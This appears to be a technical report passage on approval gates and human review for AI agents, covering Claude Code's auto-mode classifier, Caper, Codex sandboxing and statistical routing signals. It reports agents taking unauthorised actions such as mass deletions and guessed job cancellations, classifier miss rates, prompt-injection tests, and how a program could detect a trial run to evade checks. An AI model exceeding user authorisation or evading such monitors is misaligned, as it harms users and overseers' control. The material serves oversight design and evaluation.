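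Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of what changed after each command and relies on the agent to undo anything harmful. In 102 tasks with a hidden danger, the agent undid changes in 66. The harm remained in 33 of the other 36. In total, 35.3% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% under a system that kept changes only after a separate approver judged them. The two systems also differ in when the judgment happens and in the software around the agent, so the gap isn't due entirely to who does the judging.

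To enforce a gate, the organisation lets the agent propose an action but gives only a separate program the means to carry it out. For the expense agent, a payment service would hold the bank password and refuse any payment that requires approval unless the accounts department has recorded its approval for that exact amount and recipient. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

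The approval settings need the same protection. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only, even in locations where the agent can otherwise write. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't turn on automatic approval in Claude Code. If it could, anyone able to edit the project could weaken the approval requirements for everyone who opens it.

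### Ranking actions by errors removed per minute

Sorting still leaves more actions in the "ask" tier than people have time to check. Suppose action type $i$ occurs $n_i$ times a month, the agent gets it wrong with probability $p_i$, a reviewer catches a share $c_i$ of the errors, and each check takes $t_i$ minutes. Reviewing every action of that type removes $n_i p_i c_i$ errors and takes $n_i t_i$ minutes. The number of errors removed per minute is

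$$s_i = \frac{n_i p_i c_i}{n_i t_i} = \frac{p_i c_i}{t_i}$$

The plan that removes the required number of errors in the fewest minutes gates action types in descending order of score until it reaches the target. It may review only a random share of the last type. If a plan spent time on a lower-scoring type while some higher-scoring actions went unreviewed, moving one minute to the higher-scoring type would remove $s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}$ more errors in the same total time, so that plan wouldn't be the best one. The volume $n_i$ cancels out, so it affects how long the work takes but not the order.

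Consider an agent that issues refunds and changes system configurations. Refunds are wrong 2% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and a check takes 2 minutes. Configuration changes are wrong 1% of the time, reviewers catch 80%, and a check takes 10 minutes.

$$s_{\text{refund}} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{2} = 0.006 \qquad s_{\text{config}} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.0008$$

Reviewing all 1,000 refunds in a month would take 2,000 minutes and remove 12 errors, or one about every 167 minutes. Reviewing the month's 200 configuration changes would take just as long but remove only 1.6 errors, or one every 1,250 minutes.

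This score treats a wrong refund and a wrong configuration change as equally bad. If a bad configuration change can take down the whole shop, the organisation can multiply the score for configuration changes by a weight $w_i$. With a weight of 50, they score 0.04 and come first. Any weight above 7.5 gives the same order, so the organisation doesn't need to know whether the right weight is 30 or 50.

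The weight should apply to the limit on severe losses, not to the reliability target $Y$. An organisation with both constraints can first require approval for actions that could breach the loss limit, then use unweighted scores to choose which other actions need approval to reach $Y$.

When the organisation ranks actions for the reliability target, $c_i$ should count only the errors that end in a correct result, because refusing a wrong refund doesn't complete the case.

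Reviewers also introduce errors by rejecting correct actions. Suppose they reject 1% of correct actions and nobody fixes this later. On average, reviewing a refund then removes 0.012 errors and adds 0.0098, for a net gain of 0.0022, or 0.0011 per minute of review. Reviewing a configuration change removes 0.008 errors and adds 0.0099, so it makes the system less reliable if all errors are weighted equally. In practice the loss is smaller because the agent can usually resubmit a rejected action, but false rejections can still easily outweigh the benefit of review when errors are rare.

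The organisation can often do better by splitting a type of action into groups with different error rates. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refunds go to a bank account that the customer has just changed. These are wrong 11% of the time and the other 900 are wrong 1% of the time, so the average is still 2%. Refunds to changed accounts score 0.033 and the rest score 0.003. Checking only those 100 refunds takes 200 minutes and removes 6.6 errors. Checking all 1,000 would take ten times as long and remove less than twice as many errors.

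An automated checker uses almost no human time, so the ranking rule puts it before any human reviewer. The main drawbacks are then the actions it wrongly allows or wrongly blocks.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model that allows or blocks an action) makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the agent proposes an action.

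The program first checks whether the action needs to go to the classifier. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user has allowed through a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also run without the classifier, because the user can review and undo them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, external tool calls, changes outside the project and requests to launch more agents all go to the classifier.

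In the original design, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain prompt injections. The classifier did worse on actions that exceeded the user's wishes when both were included. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The drawback of the chosen design is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

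The classifier then works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, a second stage rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

Both stages apply more than 20 rules against things like destroying data, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and bypassing review on shared systems. Some narrow exceptions allow harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software the project already lists. The classifier also has to decide what the user authorised. By default it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. (A branch is a separate line of work on the same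 code.)

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If it is running without a user interface, it stops.

Two further checks cover what this process would miss. A separate program scans tool results for prompt injections and warns the agent when it finds one. The classifier also checks any work the agent assigns to another agent before handing it over. The second agent receives the assignment as if the user had written it, so everything in it would look authorised. The classifier checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

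### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic reports that its auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees. It let through 17% of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

The 17% is uncertain because the sample is small. If it means nine of the 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

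The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions over a stricter gate by adding the second stage, which cut false blocks by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses.

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 others. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, contained a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False blocks alone could produce that figure, since at the 0.4% rate a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of containing one.

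In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is much better than having no prompts but may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

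### What has changed since

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

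The classifier now checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted location, and it sees whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The original design limited it to messages and tool calls. Anthropic also added "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets outside that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

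Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions, then tested it again after Anthropic strengthened it. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed its attacks to defeat the classifier, while the 17% miss rate came from 52 overeager actions in real work, so the 7% doesn't replace it. Anthropic hasn't published new results on the original test sets, so nobody outside the company knows the current rates on them.

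Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and those who approve manually may be doing riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The company has stronger evidence from an experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

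### The stress test with 128 ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests whose goal is clear but whose exact scope isn't. Its 128 prompts covered four infrastructure tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where similarly named jobs belong to other people. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could match and whether they concerned a test or production system. A fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the system determined which targets the user had authorised.

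The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the unauthorised actions, which is the reported 81% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). That percentage is a share of unauthorised actions, not of the 128 requests. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%.

Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically, and 51 of these were unauthorised. In the test environment, the lists of jobs and stored files were project files, and the agent edited them when it couldn't find the usual command. On a real cluster, the list of jobs would normally be on a server, and editing a project file wouldn't change it, so the test probably exaggerates this problem for many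 users. The problem is realistic for teams that control their infrastructure through project files, because an edit there can later change a live system.

Excluding these edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3% (64 of the 91 unauthorised actions the classifier checked), so most of the difference from Anthropic's figure must come from the cases themselves. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the classifier couldn't see the tool results that would show who owned a job. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where an overeager action may look more obviously wrong. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable and don't treat theirs as a refutation of Anthropic's. In their test, the classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked.

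Still, the result is more worrying than a difference in difficulty suggests, because auto mode let through many actions of the kind it is designed to block. Anthropic's examples of such actions include a mass deletion after a request to "clean up old branches" and guessing which job to cancel after "cancel my job". In the stress test, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions in the branch tasks and 17 of 32 in the job tasks. All the branch deletions used ordinary commands that the classifier checked.

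The classifier's decisions also seemed to depend more on how alarming a command looked than on whether the user had authorised it. It missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions on production systems, compared with 88.1% on test systems, but it also blocked more authorised actions on production systems (34.8%) than on test systems (9.2%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

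The study used one model, one run per prompt and a version of auto mode from before the later changes. Another Claude model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole gap between this study's 81% miss rate and the other's 17%, although the additional information the classifier now receives might narrow it. An organisation using the ranking rule therefore has two estimates of the same gate's catch rate, 83% and 19%, and should measure the rate on its own actions before relying on either.

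### Judging the effects of a command

Wu and colleagues argue that classifiers like this one fail because they can't determine what a command will do. Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace without network access, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and gives a separate model a short report. If that model approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

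One study compared several approval gates on 682 coding tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. The share of tasks that ended in harm was 19.7% with no approval, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode, and 6.7% with Caper. The no-approval and auto mode figures come from agents running in different software, so the difference between them only roughly measures what auto mode adds. The fairest comparison replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, which reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% of tasks. On 102 tasks with the danger hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run, the same replacement reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

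Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they did not test the product that Anthropic sells. They also designed Caper and built the benchmark on which it does best.

The part of the experiment that varies only the evidence is more convincing. Each hidden danger had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Giving Caper's approver a report of effects reduced the share of safe twins it blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and reduced harm from 17.6% to 7.8%. Asking a model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

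A trial run is quick and cheap, with a median approval time of 3.2 seconds and an API cost of about two cents per task. But it only works for actions that the system can undo, so emails and bank transfers still need a decision beforehand. An attacker could also write a program that detects the trial and does nothing harmful until it ends.

### Approval settings in OpenAI's Codex

Codex relies more on limiting what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in access levels: read-only, writing within the workspace, and full access without local restrictions. By default, in a version-controlled project, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the workspace without asking. It has no network access there,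 and it asks before using the internet or editing files outside the workspace.

The main approval policy is "on-request", in which Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't ask and works within the limits the user has set. This is quite safe with read-only access, but with full access there are neither approval requests nor a sandbox. A "granular" policy lets the user see some kinds of request and reject others automatically. OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 also lists "untrusted", under which Codex asks before any command outside a set of known safe ones. According to the personal blog post *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, version 0.149.0 removed this option on 20 August 2026.

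Another setting controls who answers approval requests. By default the user does, but under Auto-review a separate agent decides. It allows low-risk and medium-risk requests where the policy permits, requires clear enough authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the mode that asks the user is always available, but Auto-review and full access appear in the menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

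| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with workspace access |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Runs | Runs, except in protected folders |
| Run a command that stays in the project | Classifier decides, unless a narrow rule allows it | Runs |
| Edit a file outside the project | Classifier decides | User or Auto-review decides |
| Use the internet from a command | Classifier decides, unless a narrow rule allows it | User or Auto-review decides |

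The main difference, in the second row, is that Codex's reviewer checks only requests that already need approval, so a command that destroys work inside the project runs without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested would never have reached its reviewer. However, the default sandbox blocks a command that tries to upload a password, even if every model involved has misjudged it.

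Codex also has some approval rules that depend on the action. A tool in a connected app always needs approval if its developer has labelled it destructive, which protects the user only if the label is correct. OpenAI's own staff use Codex with Auto-review. In their setup, Codex can contact expected network destinations without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't contact blocked ones.

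The one direct comparison of the two products covers only prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attack attempts against each model in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so the test mostly compares the models. With full access, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sandbox and Auto-review together stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which the test didn't cover.

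## Which finished results go to a human reviewer

Much of an agent's output does not need to be used immediately. For example, when an agent enters supplier invoices into an accounting system, the records have no effect until the next payment run. A person can check a finished record before then instead of approving each action that led to it. The organisation has to choose which records to check.

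### The threshold rule

The usual rule compares a routing signal $s$ with a threshold $t$. The signal can be any score the organisation can observe without knowing the right answer, such as the agent's stated confidence. If $s \ge t$, the system accepts the result. Otherwise the result goes to a person, who can confirm it, correct it or redo the work.

Every case takes exactly one of these two routes, so the probability of success is

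$$R = P(\text{accepted}) \, P(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) + P(\text{reviewed}) \, P(\text{success} \mid \text{reviewed})$$

Let $c$ be the share of cases accepted without review, $a$ the accuracy among those cases, and $h$ the review success rate. Then

$$R = c \cdot a + (1-c) \cdot h$$

The agent's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so two agents that are right equally often can give different reliabilities.

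$R$ is a weighted average of $a$ and $h$, so it always lies between them. If both are below the target, no division of the work between agent and reviewer can reach it.

### A thousand invoices

Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices and reports high, middling or low confidence in each.

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Wrong | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 3 | 99.5% |
| Middling | 250 | 25 | 90% |
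| Low | 150 | 45 | 70% |

Without review, the agent gets 927 of 1,000 invoices (92.7%) right. The reliability target is 97%, and a reviewed invoice ends up correct 96% of the time. The threshold for sending an invoice to a reviewer can be set at four points.

| Invoices reviewed | Correct without review | Correct after review | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 927 | 0 | 92.7% |
| Low | 822 | 144 | 96.6% |
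| Low and middling | 597 | 384 | 98.1% |
| All | 0 | 960 | 96.0% |

The only policy that meets the target is to review the low- and medium-confidence invoices and leave the high-confidence ones unreviewed. Reviewing everything fails because the agent is more accurate than the reviewer on the high-confidence invoices, as it is on the most confident expense claims. Review reduces the number of correct high-confidence invoices from 597 to 576.

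The successful policy exceeds the target by 11 correct invoices. Reviewing only the low group falls four short of the target, and each middling invoice reviewed adds 0.06 correct invoices on average. The company could therefore review the low group plus 67 randomly chosen middling invoices, for a total of 217 reviews instead of 400. This leaves no margin for error in the estimates. With a signal that had more than three levels, the company could pick out the most doubtful middling invoices and might review even fewer.

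The company may not be sure about the 96%. If it reviews the low and middling groups, it needs $597 + 400h \ge 970$, so $h$ must be at least 93.25%. In general, the lowest review success rate at which a policy still reaches the target is

$$h_{\min} = \frac{Y - c \cdot a}{1 - c}$$

The break-even value is 98.7% for the policy that reviews only the low group and 97% for full review. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this value with the policy so that the organisation can check whether its actual reviewers meet it.

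### Why the review success rate depends on the policy

The example assumed that the reviewer gets 96% of every group right. This is plausible if the reviewer ignores the agent's entry, redoes each invoice from scratch and finds all three groups equally hard. A reviewer who checks the agent's entry starts from something that is usually correct. Let $p$ be the share of reviewed invoices that the agent got wrong, $f$ the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes, and $b$ the share of correct invoices that the reviewer spoils. Then

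$$h = p f + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If the reviewer fixes 89% of errors and spoils 1% of correct invoices, $h$ is 96% for the low group, 98% for the middling group and 99% for the high group. Reviewing the low and middling groups then gives a reliability of 98.6%. Reviewing everything now meets the target too, at 98.3%, but takes 600 more reviews.

Selective policies tend to send people harder cases, but in this model they would lower $h$ even if the cases were no harder, because a better signal sends the reviewer a larger share of errors. If the company measured this reviewer on random invoices, it would find a success rate of 98.3% and overestimate the reviewer's success rate on the low group. The company should measure $h$ on the cases the policy would send.

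Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, similarly measures the effect of replacing an agent's answer as recoveries minus harms. A signal that identifies errors perfectly can still be worthless if whoever takes over also makes errors. In Sethi's tests of automatic replacement with a small model, the score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the check changed no outcomes and used 4.32 times as many model calls as running without it.

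### Ranking and calibration

A threshold only requires a signal that scores likely failures lower than likely successes. Calibration instead requires the stated probabilities to match how often results are right. For example, 90% of the invoices that a calibrated agent marks "90%" are correct.

An agent that states 92.7% confidence on every invoice in the example is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which invoices to review. Another agent might state 99% on the high group, 98% on the middling group and 97% on the low group. This agent is badly overconfident, since only 70% of the low group is correct, but a threshold between 98% and 99% gives exactly the policy that met the target.

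Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a case of good calibration with poor ranking. They asked models to estimate the probability that finished code changes were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, reduced the typical gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to one. But it maps every estimate through the same rising curve, so it doesn't change their order, which was only slightly better than random.

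Calibration does matter when someone treats the stated number as a probability. A company with a 97% target might set the threshold at 97%. With the overconfident agent above, the company would accept every invoice and end up at 92.7%. Choosing the threshold from test cases with known answers is safer.

### Measuring how well a signal ranks

The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted results for each share of the work accepted. In the invoice example, the error rate is 0.5% when the company accepts the 60% of results with the highest confidence, 3.3% at 85% and 7.3% at 100%. With a useful signal, the error rate falls as the company accepts a smaller share.

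AURC, the area under this curve, is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 0.016 for the invoices. Routing at random would give 0.073, and a signal that ranked all 73 errors below every correct result would give 0.003. AURC also falls when the agent makes fewer errors, even if the signal is no better at finding them.

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks results. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct result scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the signal is no better than chance, 1 means every correct result scores higher than every wrong one, and anything below 0.5 means wrong results tend to score higher than correct ones. The invoice signal has an AUROC of 0.86, better than most agents achieve in the studies below.

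An organisation needs to know both how often an agent is right and how well its signal ranks right results above wrong ones, because the two can be unrelated. Across the 16 agents in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC, which measures that ranking.

AUROC summarises performance across every possible threshold, but a deployed policy uses only one. A signal may separate the worst results well but rank the rest poorly, and whether this matters depends on the target. Before choosing between two signals, the organisation should calculate how many reviews each would need to reach $Y$. If 60% of results share the top score, no threshold can accept only half of all results. To accept half, the organisation has to choose among the tied results at random or use a second signal.

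### Stated confidence

Asking the agent how sure it is costs almost nothing. The results range from useless to quite good.

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 hard programming tasks to three models. A fresh instance of the same model then read each finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. These estimates had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work began scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change raises the model's estimate. In one case, the model estimated 45% before the work began, citing a specific setting it couldn't verify. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, which failed.

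Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating improved the ranking for two of the three, to 0.57 and 0.64. For the third, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so the ranking didn't improve.

Other tasks give better results. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. One of their confidence scores was the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its run had succeeded. This score had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on a general tool-use benchmark, but 0.23 to 0.66 on simulated airline customer service, where some models' less confident runs were more likely to be right. The exact airline values are unreliable because that set has only 50 tasks.

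A very simple signal may be enough for long runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence during runs of up to 50 steps didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the current step number. An organisation should test such baselines first, since counting steps doesn't require querying a model.

Stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. For this reason, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied language models in general, not just agents, advises against routing on stated confidence alone. A company that rewords its prompt should check the threshold again.

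*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. This training would help the invoice company with difficult invoices, but probably not with an occasional mistake on an easy one.

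### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to run the agent several times on the same case and accept the result if the runs agree. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking things up in several documents. When a model took at most two different routes across its ten runs, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time. With four or more routes, accuracy was 41% to 65%. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and errors, but this doesn't matter for choosing which results to review, since the organisation wants to find the hard cases anyway.

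On 100 of the questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. Combining the two was no better than using agreement alone.

Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. For GPT-5, this accepted 55.2% of the questions, with an accuracy of 88.1%. If people handled the rest with a success rate of 96%, reliability would be

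$$0.552 \times 0.881 + 0.448 \times 0.96 = 0.916$$

GPT-5 alone was right 79.6% of the time. Sending people the same number of randomly chosen questions would have raised this to about 87%, so the signal accounts for nearly five points of the policy's gain. The policy would still miss a 97% target because too many unanimous answers are wrong.

Sending a result to a reviewer only when repeated runs disagree misses errors that the agent makes on every run. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. An agent may therefore become more consistent while its remaining errors become harder to find.

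*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) found the same problem in agents that make tool calls. Two models from a widely used commercial family produced an identical call in 94% to 96% of repeats, and agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two models that varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81. A company can check how much its own agent varies by running a few dozen cases five times each.

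The comparison between runs also has to ignore harmless differences, such as an extra search or the same steps in a different order. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what an agent does each time it reaches the same situation, regardless of the step at which it gets there. With ten runs per task, this gave an average AUROC of 0.811. The best of six earlier agreement measures reached 0.729, below the 0.769 for stated confidence.

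This contradicts Mehta's finding that agreement clearly beats stated confidence. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of asking, and they predicted different things. Ma and colleagues counted a task as successful if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. Their figures therefore measure how well a signal finds tasks that an agent usually fails, but a company deciding whether to send a finished invoice entry to a reviewer needs to know whether that entry is right.

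Agreement between runs can even be a sign of failure, because when an agent fails most of the time, the runs that agree are mostly failures. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, one agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.34 on the telecom tasks, of which GPT-4o-mini completed only 11%. Ma and colleagues got their weakest scores on a shopping task in which failed and successful runs follow much the same steps.

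Repeating a task also requires an environment where the extra runs do no harm. Mehta's agents could only search and read a fixed collection, so their extra runs were harmless. An agent that pays invoices would have to do its extra runs in a copy of the system, or the company might pay the same invoice more than once.

### A separate model's judgement

A second model can judge the result instead. Zhao and colleagues at Amazon gave a smaller open model the user's request, the agent's tool descriptions and the agent's proposed action. They then used the second model's internal probabilities rather than its written opinion. One score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another measures how much seeing the user's request raises the probability it gives to the agent's exact values, such as an amount or a date. This score is better at finding a single wrong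 value, while the yes-or-no score is better when the whole approach is wrong.

For the two repetitive commercial models, the score based on values reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, well above agreement between runs. For the more varied models, it wasn't clearly better than agreement, but it needed much less compute because it takes only one pass of a small model. On difficult programming problems, the yes-or-no score reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. That result used a large second model and only 139 solutions. Over five other datasets, the average advantage was 0.02.

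Much of the benefit seems to come from reading the second model's internal probability instead of its stated confidence. When Zhao and colleagues made this switch with the same second model, AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. Many commercial models don't expose these probabilities, which is one reason to use an open model for the check.

The method failed on a customer-service benchmark where most errors were omissions. A model that scores the actions an agent took cannot score an action the agent left out. An invoice company with the same problem could use ordinary software to check for missing fields.

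Other probability scores are less dependable. Bouchard and Chauhan combined the agent's own probabilities, where available, over a whole run. One such score had an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. A company that tuned this score on retail and reused it for telecom would catch fewer failures than by picking runs for review at random.

Model judges also make mistakes, so an organisation may want to know when to trust them. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) estimates this from the judge's written reasoning, for example from whether its individual checks support its final verdict. On three public benchmarks, this estimate predicted the judge's errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66 to 0.80 for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap judge whose confident decisions stand, while a stronger model decides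 the rest. On prose without a reference answer, every judge tested performed near chance but was still confident. Such signals will probably work best where correctness is a matter of fact, as with invoices.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this either. Before the programming tasks began, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those predictions were correct.

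### Choosing a signal

| Study | Work | Stated confidence | Agreement between runs | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Hard programming tasks | 0.51–0.58 | | |
| Mehta | Questions over several documents | 0.48–0.55 | 0.65–0.74 | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Difficult programming problems | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Ma and colleagues | Household, app and shopping tasks | 0.77 | 0.73–0.81 | |
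| Bouchard and Chauhan | Tool use and customer service | 0.69 | 0.71 | |

These AUROC values are comparable only within a row. The values from Bouchard and Chauhan are averages of the best score of each type in each setting, which makes both types look better than any single score would. Their stated-confidence figure also includes the internal probability of "True".

No signal is best in every setting, so the organisation has to compare them on its own cases. Stated confidence is a sensible place to start because it takes little effort to obtain. Agreement between runs is worth trying if the agent's results vary and it can repeat the work safely. If the agent nearly always gives the same result, a signal from a separate model is more promising.

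The comparison should include the cost of the extra runs needed to measure agreement. If one agent run costs 10 cents and a review costs 4 euros, two extra runs on each of 1,000 invoices cost 200 euros, so measuring agreement is worthwhile only if it saves more than 50 reviews. With ten runs per invoice, nine of them extra, it would have to save more than 225.

### Chow's reject rule

The threshold rule is much older than language models. Chatrath and colleagues trace its optimal form to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. Suppose a wrong result costs $e$, sending a case to a person costs $d$, and the system's answer is correct with probability $q$. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-q)e$. The system should therefore accept when

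$$q \ge 1 - \frac{d}{e}$$

If a wrong invoice costs 50 euros and a review costs 4, the company should accept invoices that are at least 92% likely to be right. It would then review the low and middling groups, as before. If a review costs 6 euros, the threshold falls to 88%, the company accepts the middling invoices too, and reliability drops to 96.6%.

Under a reliability target, the organisation still uses a threshold, but sets it to meet the target instead of basing it on the price of an error. It no longer needs to know $q$ exactly if the signal ranks the cases correctly. Chow's version needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with a fixed number.

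In this form, the rule assigns the same cost, $d$, to every case handed over, whether or not the reviewer gets it right. This is reasonable if reviewers nearly always get the case right, or if they are equally likely to get any case wrong, so that the organisation can include their errors in $d$.

### When the reviewer is weak on the same cases

People often struggle with the same cases as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 60% of handwritten invoices right and the reviewer gets 65%, because some are illegible. On invoices with unusual tax rates, the agent gets 80% right and the reviewer gets 98%. A rule based on the agent's confidence sends the handwritten invoices to the reviewer first, and 100 reviews yield five more correct invoices. Reviewing 100 invoices with unusual tax rates instead would yield 18 more.

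The general form of the reliability formula explains this. Let $q(x)$ be the agent's probability of success on case $x$ and $h(x)$ the reviewer's. Then

$$R = \mathbb{E}[q(x)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ reviewed}\} \, (h(x) - q(x))\big]$$

The first term is what the agent achieves alone, and each review adds $h(x) - q(x)$. If all reviews cost the same, reviewing the cases with the largest difference first reaches the target with the fewest reviews. Ranking by the agent's confidence gives the same order only if $h(x)$ is constant or varies too little to change the order.

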